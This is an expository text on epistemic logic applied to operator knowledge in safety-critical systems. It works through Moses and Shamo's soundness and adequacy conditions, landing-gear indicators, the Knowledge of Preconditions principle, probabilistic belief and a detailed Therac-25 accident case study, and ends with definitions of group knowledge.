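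Theorem 1 can fail even when β = 0, where a "Yes" is always correct, as it is with a sound algorithm. Suppose that Bob has a coin that is either fair or two-headed. He tosses it once and answers "Yes" to "is the coin fair?" if it lands tails. A two-headed coin never lands tails, so a "Yes" is always right. In Halpern and Pucella's treatment, however, Bob's local state does not include the result of the toss. It is the same whether the coin is fair or two-headed, so K_B(the coin is fair) is false even when his algorithm answers "Yes". The locality lemma does not apply, because the algorithm's answer is not local to Bob. If the analyst adds the result to his local state, then whenever the coin lands tails, Bob knows that it is fair.

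If β is above 0, a "Yes" is only evidence for φ, and the probability that φ is true also depends on how likely φ was beforehand. Halpern and Pucella consider an algorithm that is (0.999, 0.001)-reliable. Suppose a garage uses such an algorithm to check 100,000 cars, where φ is "the brake fluid is low". If the fluid is low in 1,000 of them, the algorithm answers "Yes" for about 999 of these and about 99 of the other 99,000, so roughly 91% of the "Yes" answers are correct. If the fluid is low in only 100 cars, about 100 "Yes" answers are correct and about 100 are wrong.

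Often there is no sensible way to assign a prior probability, as when someone hands Alice a particular number and asks whether it is prime. Halpern and Pucella suggest that the agent instead work out what prior probability it would have to assume to act on a "Yes". With the algorithm above, an agent that wants to be at least 90% sure can act if it is willing to assume that φ has a prior probability of at least 1%.

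## Adequacy: the agent knows enough for its task

An operator who knows nothing passes the soundness test, because they have no false beliefs. Moses and Shamo therefore added a second test, which requires the operator to notice whenever something is wrong. Let p_bad be the proposition that the current state of the system is unacceptable. The analyst decides which states are unacceptable for each application. Moses and Shamo have in mind serious anomalies that affect safety or performance, excluding brief ones that the machine corrects by itself.

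An epistemic system E = (R, π, Θ_h) is *adequate* if it satisfies two clauses:

- **Detection clause.** The formula p_bad ⇒ K̂_h p_bad is valid in E. In words, whenever the state is unacceptable, the operator has bounded knowledge that it is.
- **Soundness clause.** E is sound.

Soundness makes K̂_h p_bad ⇒ p_bad valid, so in an adequate system the operator knows p_bad exactly when it is true. Soundness also applies to everything else on her list, so an operator who is always right about p_bad but has a false belief about the room temperature does not have adequate knowledge.

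Moses and Shamo also give a version of the requirement that seems stricter, in which the operator must know p_bad at any state that is not guaranteed to be acceptable. If this means any state where her information does not rule out p_bad, it is equivalent to the detection clause. Suppose her information does not rule out p_bad at some point. Then p_bad is true at a point where she has the same local state. By the detection clause, p_bad is on her list at that second point, and since her local state determines her list, it is also on her list at the first. Conversely, her information never rules out p_bad when the state is bad, so this version implies the detection clause.

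### Why both clauses are needed

In the car with the brake-fluid light, let p_bad be "the fluid is low". Suppose the only displayed fact is whether the light is on, and there are no automatic conclusions. The table shows whether p_bad is on the driver's list, depending on which rules she has learned.

| Learned rules | Normal world | Warning world | Silent-fault world | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
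| None | No | No | No | Detection |
| If the light is on, the fluid is low | No | Yes | No | Detection |
| If the light is on, the fluid is low; if the light is off, the fluid is low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soundness |
| *What adequacy requires* | No | Yes | Yes | |

The definition needs the soundness clause to exclude the driver who always thinks the fluid is low, and the detection clause to exclude the driver with no rules. No set of rules can produce the last row, because the driver has the same local state, and so the same list, in the normal and silent-fault worlds.

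### One indicator for three positions

Moses and Shamo give an example of an interface with this defect. An aircraft's landing gear can be up, down and locked, or moving between the two positions, and the pilot may land only when it is down and locked. A designer who wants to cut costs assumes that the wheels are either up or down and decides that a single "wheels up" indicator is enough. The indicator shows "not up" both when the gear is moving and when it is down and locked.

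Suppose a pilot is about to land, and let p_bad be "the gear is not locked down". If she has learned that "not up" means the gear is locked, she is wrong when the gear is still moving. If she has learned that "not up" means trouble, she gets a false alarm before every normal landing. If she has learned neither rule, she misses the problem when the gear is still moving. By Corollary 2, no other training would help, because she does not know p_bad even in the possible-worlds sense while the gear is moving.

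She needs more information, but not necessarily from a new display. Suppose the gear always locks within 30 seconds of the pilot moving the lever, and she has a clock and remembers when she moved it. Once 30 seconds have passed, she knows the gear is locked. But if the gear can jam halfway, she again cannot tell a jammed gear from a locked one.

US law rules out the single indicator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism* requires an indicator that shows "without ambiguity" that the gear is secured in the extended or retracted position. If the indicator relies on switches, their placement must prevent a reading of "down and locked" when the gear is not fully extended. In the model, the ban on ambiguity helps satisfy the detection clause, and the switch rule helps keep the displayed facts true.

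### When adequate knowledge is possible

The two examples have the same cause, which is the only thing that can make adequacy impossible if the analyst may freely choose the operator's epistemic setup.

**Theorem 2.** Fix the runs R and the interpretation π. Some epistemic setup for operator h makes the system adequate if and only if no local state of h occurs both at a point where p_bad is true and at one where it is false.

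*Proof.* Suppose first that the system is adequate, and that h has the same local state l at a bad point and at an acceptable one. By the detection clause, K̂_h p_bad is in Θ_h(l), so it is also true at the acceptable point. By soundness, p_bad is then true there, a contradiction.

Now suppose that no local state occurs at both kinds of point. Let f_h(l) = {p_bad} if l occurs at a bad point, and let f_h(l) be empty otherwise. Let a_h add nothing, and let there be no learned rules. If p_bad is a displayed fact at some point, then the operator's local state there also occurs at a bad point, so every point where it occurs is bad. The displayed facts are therefore always true, and the system is sound. At every bad point, p_bad is on the operator's list. ∎

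The condition is equivalent to p_bad being local to the operator. To check it, a designer can group the points of the system by the operator's local state. The condition fails if any group contains both bad and acceptable points. Moses and Shamo use the "only if" half to conclude that a design is fundamentally flawed if there is a bad point at which the operator does not know p_bad in the possible-worlds sense.

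A designer who finds such a mixed group can give the operator information that splits it, such as a second light that shows whether the brake light works. Moses and Shamo warn that adding a display for every fact an operator needs may be neither desirable nor workable. The designer can instead change the machine itself, not just the model, so that the bad points in the group cannot occur, for example by building a brake light that cannot fail silently.

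### When displays and training are fixed

In the proof of Theorem 2, the operator reads p_bad directly from her local state, however complicated the connection between them. Real operators notice only certain things and have learned only certain rules, so for them the theorem's condition is still necessary but not sufficient.

Suppose a green light comes on when the landing gear is locked. The pilot notices when the light is on, but not when it is off. Then f_h returns "the gear is locked" when the light is on and nothing when it is off. Her local state differs in the two cases, so the condition in Theorem 2 holds. But when the gear is not locked, she has no displayed facts to which she could apply a learned rule, so she cannot use one to infer that something is wrong.

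In general, let T be the operator's displayed facts and automatic conclusions at a point, and suppose that f_h and a_h are fixed but the analyst may choose any rules. If there are finitely many basic facts and at least one acceptable point, some set of rules makes the system adequate exactly when:

- every fact in T is true at every point, which is the facts clause of soundness;
- at every bad point, the facts in T together imply p_bad throughout the system.

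The second condition is necessary because p_bad can be on the list only if it is in T or follows by a valid rule from facts in T. If the first condition holds, the second is also sufficient, because the analyst can write one rule for each bad point that concludes p_bad from all the facts in T at that point.

The pilot with the green light fails the second condition, since an empty T implies nothing. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a warning sound if the crew attempt to land without the gear locked down. The sound gives the pilot a fact to notice in the bad state, so she no longer has to notice that the light is off.

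Even when both conditions hold, the operator may need more rules than anyone could learn. The operator with the ten lights needs 512 rules, one for each bad pattern, so if she can learn only fifty, she will recognise at most fifty of them.

### Having the information and using it

A sound system is adequate exactly when two formulas are valid in it:

- p_bad ⇒ K_h p_bad. The operator's information always reveals a bad state.
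- K_h p_bad ⇒ K̂_h p_bad. She draws the conclusion whenever her information supports it.

Together, the two formulas imply the detection clause. Conversely, both formulas are valid in an adequate system, because p_bad implies K̂_h p_bad, which implies K_h p_bad by Theorem 1, and K_h p_bad implies p_bad by the knowledge axiom. The first formula depends on the machine and its displays, and it fails for the driver in the silent-fault world. The second depends on the operator, and it fails for one who watches the ten lights without the right rules.

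Halpern and colleagues' work on algorithmic knowledge includes an adequacy requirement called completeness. An algorithm is *complete* if it always answers "Yes" or "No" and never "?". An agent with a sound and complete algorithm has bounded knowledge of everything it knows in the possible-worlds sense. Halpern and colleagues link completeness to expertise, since an expert has to answer "?" less often than a novice.

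Completeness for every formula is usually too strong a requirement, and often unnecessary. Halpern and colleagues consider programs with instructions such as "if you know that the message has arrived, stop sending it". A program contains only finitely many such tests, and each matters only in the local states where the agent reaches it. They therefore define completeness relative to a set of formulas and a set of local data, requiring the algorithm to return "Yes" or "No" for those formulas whenever the agent has those data.

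For an operator, the natural set of formulas contains only p_bad, and the data set contains all the data she might have. But an algorithm can be sound and complete for p_bad and still fail the detection clause. In the silent-fault world it correctly answers "No", because "No" means that the driver does not know that the fluid is low. Relative completeness guarantees that an agent makes full use of its information, while adequacy also requires that information to be enough for the task.

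An adequate operator need not have bounded knowledge that the state is acceptable when it is. By Theorem 2, her information is enough to determine this, but ¬p_bad may be missing from her list. If her task includes a step that she may take only when the state is acceptable, she also has to recognise acceptable states.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had already separated information from the ability to use it. They imagined a program that stores its beliefs as sentences of logic and looks for a strategy that it can prove will achieve its goal. Its information is adequate to solve a problem if the sentences logically imply that some strategy will solve it. To solve it, the program must also be able to find the strategy and the proof.

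The same paper introduced the term *epistemologically adequate*, which has a different meaning and applies to ways of representing the world. A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if it can express, in practice, the facts that the person or machine actually has. Describing the world as a collection of interacting particles may be consistent with all the facts, but nobody can use that description to express that John is at home. Ordinary language can, though McCarthy and Hayes note that it cannot express what people know about how to recognise a particular face. Moses and Shamo use the term, in the form "epistemically adequate", for the kind of model of human knowledge they hope to develop. A model can be adequate in this sense and still describe an operator whose knowledge is inadequate for the task. The three-world model of the car, for example, accurately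 represents the driver's ignorance.

### Knowing too late

Moses and Shamo write that an operator with adequate knowledge can recognise unsafe states and avoid them, but their two clauses cover only recognition. Suppose an aircraft has no gear indicator, and p_bad is "the aircraft is on the runway without its gear locked down". The pilot hears the fuselage scraping along the runway whenever this happens, and at no other time. With the right rule, her knowledge is adequate, but it comes too late for her to avoid the unsafe state.

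One answer is to choose a p_bad that becomes true earlier. In Moses and Shamo's example of the pilot on final approach, p_bad becomes true only once she can no longer go around, so the detection clause requires nothing of her until it is too late. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the warning earlier, while there is still time to lock the gear or go around. If p_bad becomes true when the warning is required, a pilot with adequate knowledge can still prevent the accident.

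An early p_bad does not help when the operator's own action causes the harm immediately. She then has to know beforehand that it is safe to act. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proved a general principle about such cases. It uses two definitions:

- A fact ψ is a *necessary condition* for agent i's action α if ψ is true at every point where i performs α.
- An action α is a *conscious action* of agent i if i's local state determines whether i performs it. The term does not imply awareness, and a very simple machine can have conscious actions.

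By the **Knowledge of Preconditions** principle, if ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action α of agent i, then so is K_i ψ.

*Proof.* The fact "i is performing α" is local to i, because α is a conscious action, and it implies ψ throughout the system. By the locality lemma, i knows ψ whenever it performs α. ∎

Moses illustrates the principle with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses her. The bank's rule depends only on her account, not on what the machine knows. But if the machine paid Alice without the connection, it would also pay a customer with an empty account whose request looked the same.

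The principle gives a second argument against the "wheels up" indicator. The pilot may land only if the gear is locked, so by the principle she must know that it is locked when she lands. With this indicator alone, she never knows this. If her local state determines whether she lands, she either never lands or lands with the gear unlocked in some runs.

What an agent must learn to know a precondition depends on the whole system, as another of Moses's examples shows. Four agents in a row each have a number, and Agent 1 has to print only the largest. Agent 1 has 75 and hears from Agent 2 that Agent 2 has 100. If Agent 3 might have 150, Agent 1 cannot print 100. But if the numbers travel along the row from Agent 4, and each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it receives, a message of "100" from Agent 2 is enough. If Agent 1 thinks there might be a fifth agent, even learning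 all four numbers is not enough.

The principle concerns possible-worlds knowledge, so a designer can use it to work out what information the agent must have. Moses adds that the agent must also detect that it has this knowledge. For a human operator, the precondition must be on her list of bounded knowledge. If a pilot's instruments show that the gear is locked but she has not learned to read them, she must either rely on luck when she lands or refuse to land when she safely could.

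Moses's theorem covers only actions that the agent's local state determines. It does not cover an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to act, or a process in an asynchronous system, where something outside the process may decide when it can move. Moses notes that variants of the theorem hold in these settings. The theorem also does not cover human slips, since a pilot may hit a switch by accident. To prevent such slips, the Code of Federal Regulations forbids any switch for silencing the gear warning that is so readily available that the crew could operate it inadvertently or by reflex.

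The principle also does not help with trouble that arises without any action by the agent, such as a brake-fluid leak on the motorway. In that case, the driver depends on detection and on a p_bad that becomes true while she can still stop.

### False alarms and degrees of belief

Under the two clauses of adequacy, a single missed fault or false alarm in any run, however unlikely, makes the system inadequate. The Code of Federal Regulations is less strict about the warning sound for landing gear. It requires manufacturers to design the warning system to "minimize false or inappropriate alerts". It also allows systems that suppress the warning, provided that they are improbable to fail in a way that stops the warning from working.

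If a local state occurs at both bad and acceptable points, the operator has to risk one kind of error or the other. The better choice depends on probabilities and costs, which the model does not contain. Suppose that one in 10,000 cars whose brake light is off has low fluid. A needless garage visit costs $100, and driving on with low fluid costs $500,000 on average. Driving on whenever the light is off then costs an average of $50 per car, while a garage visit costs about $100, so the driver should drive on. If one car in 1,000 had low fluid, driving on would cost $500 on average, and she should go to the garage. She does not know whether the fluid is low in either case.

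Zamir and Moses (2020) extend the Knowledge of Preconditions principle to probabilities in *Probably Approximately Knowing*. They consider finite systems in which every agent knows the time and every run has a probability. An agent's *degree of belief* in φ is the probability of φ given the agent's local state. They replace the strict necessary condition with a *probabilistic constraint*, which requires φ to be true with probability at least p when the agent performs α.

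In the main example, Alice and Bob should fire together, but each message between them has a 10% chance of being lost. If Alice has the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages and then fires two steps after the start, whatever she hears back. If Bob receives at least one message, he replies "Yes" and fires at the same time as Alice. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. When Alice fires, Bob must also fire with probability at least 0.95. The actual probability is 0.99, since both messages are lost 1% of the time.

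| What Alice hears | Probability, given that she fires | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

In the last row, Alice fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. The protocol still meets the requirement, because this rarely happens. The principle therefore does not hold if we simply replace "knows" with "believes to degree p".

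Zamir and Moses proved that an agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ is true when it acts. Alice's average is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is also the probability that φ is true when she acts.

The theorem assumes that, given the agent's local state, φ is independent of whether the agent performs the action α. This holds if the local state determines the action, or if φ depends only on what has happened so far. The assumption can fail when an agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to perform α, and let φ be "I am not performing α". Before the toss, its degree of belief in φ is one half, but φ is never true when it performs α.

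It follows that an agent that usually acts correctly usually has good grounds for acting. Suppose φ is true with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts. Its average doubt about φ is then ε², so its doubt can exceed ε with probability at most ε. With ε = 0.1, an agent that is right 99% of the times it acts must be at least 90% sure at least 90% of those times. With ε = 0, the agent is always certain when it acts, as in the original principle.

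An agent can meet the constraint even if its belief rarely reaches the required threshold p. Zamir and Moses describe an agent that acts in every run, where φ is true with probability p. With a small probability ε, the agent receives a message that proves φ, and otherwise its belief in φ is slightly below p. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, it meets the constraint exactly, although it is certain of φ in only 1% of runs and about 94.9% sure in the rest.

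Courts use thresholds of this kind. Moses observes that if a legal system must jail only the guilty, a judge must know that a defendant is guilty before jailing them. Zamir and Moses point out that criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which one can read as a very high degree of belief, while civil courts in the UK decide on the balance of probabilities.

The same approach gives a graded version of the soundness clause if we treat raising the alarm as the action and p_bad as the condition. If 95% of an operator's alarms are genuine, then on average she is 95% sure of p_bad when she raises one. A graded detection clause needs a separate probability, that she raises the alarm when the state is bad. Otherwise she could satisfy the soundness constraint by raising the alarm only in the rare cases when she is certain and staying silent through every other fault.

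## The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Moses and Shamo used it to try out soundness and adequacy on a real system. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete.

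Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a beam of electrons over the area to be treated. In X-ray mode, the beam hit a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that this mode needed a beam about 100 times stronger. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The turntable also had a third position, with a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to be on in that position.

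The main danger was that the machine would fire a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that prevented this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to prevent it.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half of the people who receive it.

| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Cause |
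|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Never established |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | Never established |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Minor disability and scarring | Never established |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later | Editing fault |
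| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later | Editing fault |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose | Counter fault |

Moses and Shamo modelled the editing fault. In March 1986, an experienced operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The console showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. Pauses were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient was getting up to find help when the second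 dose hit him.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, and they found that it depended on how fast she edited.

Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description of the software:

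1. Once the operator had entered the mode, one routine loaded the matching beam settings and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the software marked data entry as complete.
3. The magnet routine was meant to check for edits throughout the eight seconds. A programming error made it stop checking after the first short delay.
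4. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the software went on to the next phase with the old beam settings.
5. Meanwhile, a separate routine had read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to match it.

The patients at Tyler therefore received a beam set for X-rays while the turntable was in the electron position, so neither the target nor the filter was in the beam's path.

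### The model

Moses and Shamo use two agents, the operator h and the device a. They leave out the environment because the device is deterministic, so the environment plays no essential part. They also assume that the device works as designed, so the model contains no runs in which it malfunctions. The operator's local state has two parts, both of which she reads from the console:

- data entry: *none*, *initial* (she has entered a prescription) or *modified* (she has edited it);
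- system status: *not ready*, *ready* or *treating*.

The device's local state records whether it has data, whether it has registered an edit, and its own status. In each round, the operator can enter or edit data, press the treatment key, or do nothing. The device can process data, treat, or do nothing. If the device has unprocessed data, it always processes them in the next round. The model represents an edit that is too fast as one the operator makes during that same round. Treatment ends the run.

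The basic facts are:

- p_1: the operator has not yet entered any data;
- p_2: she has finished entering the original data;
- p_3: she has finished editing the data;
- p_4: the device has processed the edited data;
- p_5: the device is ready to treat;
- p_6: the device is treating.

A state is unacceptable if the device is treating a patient without having processed the operator's edit, so

p_bad = p_3 ∧ ¬p_4 ∧ p_6.

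### Two runs that end in the same operator state

In the *fast* run, the operator edits the data while the device is processing the original entry. In the *slow* run, she edits the data after the device has finished. Each row shows what happened in the round before that time and the operator's resulting local state.

| Time | Fast run | Operator's state | Slow run | Operator's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
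| 0 | (start) | None, not ready | (start) | None, not ready |
| 1 | She enters data | Initial, not ready | She enters data | Initial, not ready |
| 2 | She edits while the device processes the original data | Modified, ready | The device processes the original data | Initial, ready |
| 3 | She starts treatment | **Modified, treating** | She edits | Modified, not ready |
| 4 | | | The device processes the edit | Modified, ready |
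| 5 | | | She starts treatment | **Modified, treating** |

**Theorem 3.** No epistemic setup for the operator makes this system adequate.

*Proof.* At time 3 of the fast run, the operator has edited the data, the device has not processed the edit, and it is treating, so p_bad is true. At time 5 of the slow run, the device has processed the edit, so p_bad is false. The operator is in the state (modified, treating) at both points. She therefore does not know p_bad at the first point in the possible-worlds sense. By Corollary 2, no sound setup gives her bounded knowledge of p_bad there. Every sound setup thus fails the detection clause, and an unsound setup is not adequate by definition. ∎

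Training cannot help this operator, because the proof covers every set of rules she could learn. The same argument applies just before treatment. Her state is (modified, ready) both at time 2 of the fast run and at time 4 of the slow run, so she cannot tell whether it is safe to press the key.

### Corrections to the printed version

The model as printed contains several slips, and the account above corrects them.

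The most important discrepancy concerns p_bad. Moses and Shamo describe it in words as a state in which the operator has modified the data, but their formula is ¬p_4 ∧ p_6, without p_3. If the operator never edits, the device has no modified data to process, so p_4 is false and the formula makes every unedited treatment unacceptable. The theorem still holds, because the two runs above both contain an edit. But under this formula, an operator with adequate knowledge would have to conclude that something was wrong whenever an unedited treatment began.

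The operator may also edit more than once, so p_4 must mean that the device has processed her *latest* edit. Otherwise, p_4 could stay true after a second edit that the device missed.

According to the heading above the proof, a *sound* setup is impossible, but the proof shows only that an *adequate* one is impossible. A setup that lists what the console displays, with no learned rules, is sound because it contains no falsehoods. Elsewhere in the paper, Moses and Shamo argue that soundness fails because, in the fast run, the operator reads "the device is ready to treat" from the console when it is false. Whether it is false depends on what p_5 means. If it means that the device's status is "ready", it is true in both runs. If it means that the device will use the values on the screen, it is false in the fast run, and a setup that includes it as a displayed fact violates the facts clause.

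The remaining slips are minor. The list of the operator's local states omits (modified, treating), which the proof depends on, although her protocol includes it. The appendix swaps the main text's names for the two runs, and the proof counts time from 1, although runs start at time 0.

### An operator who remembers

Theorem 3 also depends on the operator's local state having no memory and no clock, which means she can use only what is on the console now. Yet the console differs between the two runs when she makes her edit, showing "ready" in the slow run and "not ready" in the fast run.

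Suppose her local state also records each edit and what the console showed when she made it. In this model, the device misses an edit exactly when it is busy processing, and the console then shows "not ready". Her record of the latest edit therefore determines whether p_bad is true once treatment starts, so p_bad is local to her. By Theorem 2, some setup now makes the system adequate. One learned rule is enough: "if I made my latest edit while the console showed 'not ready', and the machine is treating, the state is unacceptable."

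Timing was a similar clue on the real machine. Leveson and Turner report that the fault occurred when the operator entered the mode, changed it and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. An operator who had a clock and remembered her keystrokes would have had most of the information she needed, but not the rule linking the keystrokes and their timing to the fault, which nobody knew until Hager worked it out.

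The theorem shows that an operator who relied on the console at Tyler could not have detected the fault. It does not rule out that the operators could have known in some other way. For a designer this is still a serious objection. Hager needed practice before he could edit fast enough to trigger the fault at will, and it would be unreasonable to make a patient's safety depend on an operator timing her own typing.

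### The redesign

Moses and Shamo propose that an edit should turn the ready indicator red and block any further action by the system. Once the device had processed the new data, it would send a "data ready" signal to the console. They add a proposition p_7, "the value of the data-ready signal is no", and state that the operator's knowledge is now satisfactory. For the proof, they refer to a Theorem 4 in the appendix, but the appendix contains no such theorem, only a remark that the result is straightforward.

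The missing argument is short.

**Theorem 4.** If the device never treats while the operator's latest edit is unprocessed, every sound setup is adequate.

*Proof.* The formula p_3 ∧ ¬p_4 ∧ p_6 is false at every point, so p_bad never occurs. The implication p_bad ⇒ K̂_h p_bad is therefore valid whatever is on the operator's list, and the detection clause holds. ∎

The theorem covers an operator with no displayed facts and no learned rules, so she could pass both tests without seeing anything. The improvement comes entirely from the block, not from the red indicator.

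To see what the indicator can do by itself, suppose the machine displays the signal but still lets the operator start treatment. Bad states are possible again, but her local state now includes the signal. The rule

p_3 ∧ p_6 ∧ p_7 ⇒ K̂_h p_bad

is valid, and it applies at every bad point, so the system is adequate because of what she knows. However, she learns of the problem only when the beam is already on, and simulations of the first Tyler accident suggest that the patient received the overdose in less than a second. The signal protects the patient only if she notices it beforehand and waits.

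Both versions also require a change inside the device, since changing only the console would not have worked. At time 2 of the fast run, the device has not registered the edit, so its local state is the same as at time 2 of the slow run, when there has been no edit. A device whose local state determines what it does will act the same way in both cases, so it cannot turn a light red or block treatment in only one of them.

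AECL's repair changed what the software recorded. The magnet routine now checked for edits until it had set all the magnets, and a new variable showed whether the cursor had left the bottom of the screen.

Prevention can work without knowledge, as it did with the Therac-20, which had the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using the machine. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. The protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the fault had injured no one, although nobody there had known it existed.

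The other case is AECL's first response to the Tyler accidents. On April 15, 1986, it sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts, so that operators would have to re-enter the whole prescription after a mistake. In the model, the operator can then no longer edit, so p_3 is never true, there are no bad states, and the system is adequate. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards. The adequacy test cannot capture this objection because p_bad never occurs if everyone obeys the instruction, whereas an operator who did not know the reason for the tape might well have removed it.

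### What the model leaves out

The model does not cover the second dose in the first Tyler accident, because every run ends with treatment. By then, the operator had seen a sign that something was wrong, the error message "Malfunction 54". An AECL technician later testified that this message meant the dose had been either too high or too low. Either would have been a reason to stop. But the hospital's only explanation of the message was a sheet that called it a "dose input 2" error, and the operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes.

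The rest of her information was false. The instruments that measured the dose gave a low reading because they could not handle such a concentrated beam, so the console showed a severe underdose. If the displayed facts include "the patient has received 6 units", the facts clause fails. Her training may have violated the rules clause too. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Malfunctions were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 on some days, all attributed to low dose rates.

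Two monitors could have corrected the operator's false beliefs. During the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. During the second, the audio monitor worked. The operator heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and went into the room instead of pressing the key to proceed. He received one dose, where the first patient had received two, but it killed him. Working monitors might have spared the first patient the second dose, but they could not have prevented the first dose in either accident.

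The model also includes only one fault, and the 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. While preparing a treatment, the software repeatedly ran a routine that added 1 to a counter. It checked the position of the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command to move the turntable into position at exactly such a moment, and the beam came on while the mirror was still in its path.

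This operator could not have distinguished this moment from any other by remembering his own actions. He would have had to look at the turntable, as AECL told users to do after the accident. An analyst who had modelled only the editing fault and found the redesigned machine adequate would have learned nothing about this fault. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe.

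They also call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. In their view, AECL's main mistakes included poor software engineering, failure to follow up reports of injuries, and reliance on software where earlier machines had hardware protection. No display or training could have replaced that protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹.

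This does not contradict Moses and Shamo's result. Leveson and Turner make much the same point when they write that one cannot leave checking to operators without giving them a way to detect errors. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. Moses and Shamo look first for the information the operator lacks. Leveson (2017), reviewing the accidents thirty years later in *The Therac-25*, argues that it is unrealistic to rely on operators to detect errors and recover before an accident, especially without support from the machine.

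The final repair plan, of July 1987, gave operators meaningful error messages and a visible signal of the turntable's position. It also added a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and interlocks that kept the beam off when the turntable was out of place. The FDA had insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable because the accidents had convinced it that software alone could not ensure safety.

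Other hospitals had some of the missing information. Soon after the first accident, the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could fire without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. In February 1986, AECL wrote to Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated an injury at Hamilton the previous summer. Hager says AECL told him the same thing after the first Tyler accident. At that point four hospitals had each seen at least one patient with unexplained burns, and users learned of the other cases mostly from one another.

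## Tasks that need a group to know something

In the Therac-25 model, neither the operator's local state nor the device's is enough to reveal that the device has missed an edit, but the two together are. If the operator edits at most once, and during treatment her state is "modified" while the device's is "no edit registered", the device must have missed the edit.

Soundness and adequacy apply to a single operator. For a team, the analyst also has to decide which members need to know a fact and whether they need to know that the others know it.

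### Levels of group knowledge

Halpern and Moses defined several ways in which a group G can know a fact φ:

- *Distributed knowledge*, D_G φ. Someone who had the local states of all the members would know φ.
- *Someone knows*, S_G φ. At least one member knows φ.
- *Everyone knows*, E_G φ. Each member knows φ.
- *Iterated knowledge*, E_G^k φ. E_G^1 φ is E_G φ, and E_G^(k+1) φ means that everyone in G knows E_G^k φ. So E_G^2 φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
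- *Common knowledge*, C_G φ. E_G^k φ is true for every k ≥ 1.

Each level implies the weaker ones (the subscript G is left out when the group is clear):

C φ ⇒ … ⇒ E^2 φ ⇒ E φ ⇒ S φ ⇒ D φ ⇒ φ.

The levels of group knowledge coincide if every member's local state is the content of one shared memory, since whatever one member knows is then common knowledge. They differ when the members have separate information.

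A diagram makes the definitions easier to apply. Draw a dot for each point of the system, and join two dots with a line labelled i if agent i cannot distinguish them. Every dot also has a line to itself. Then:

- E^k φ is true at a point if φ is true at every dot within k steps, using only lines that belong to members of the group;
- C φ is true if φ is true at every dot that such steps can reach, however many it takes;
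- D φ is true if φ is true at every dot joined to the present one by a line for every member at once.

In the brake-fluid example, the diagram is a row of three worlds: normal, silent-fault and warning. The driver's line joins the first two, and the mechanic's joins the last two. At the warning world, both know that the fluid is low, so E(the fluid is low) is true. But the normal world, where the fluid is fine, is two steps away, so the mechanic does not know that the driver knows, and E^2(the fluid is low) is false.

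In the silent-fault world, the driver sees that the light is off and the mechanic sees that the fluid is low. They have distributed knowledge that the light is faulty, although neither knows it. The lines connect all three worlds, so only facts true in all three are common knowledge, such as "if the fluid is low and the light is off, the light is faulty".

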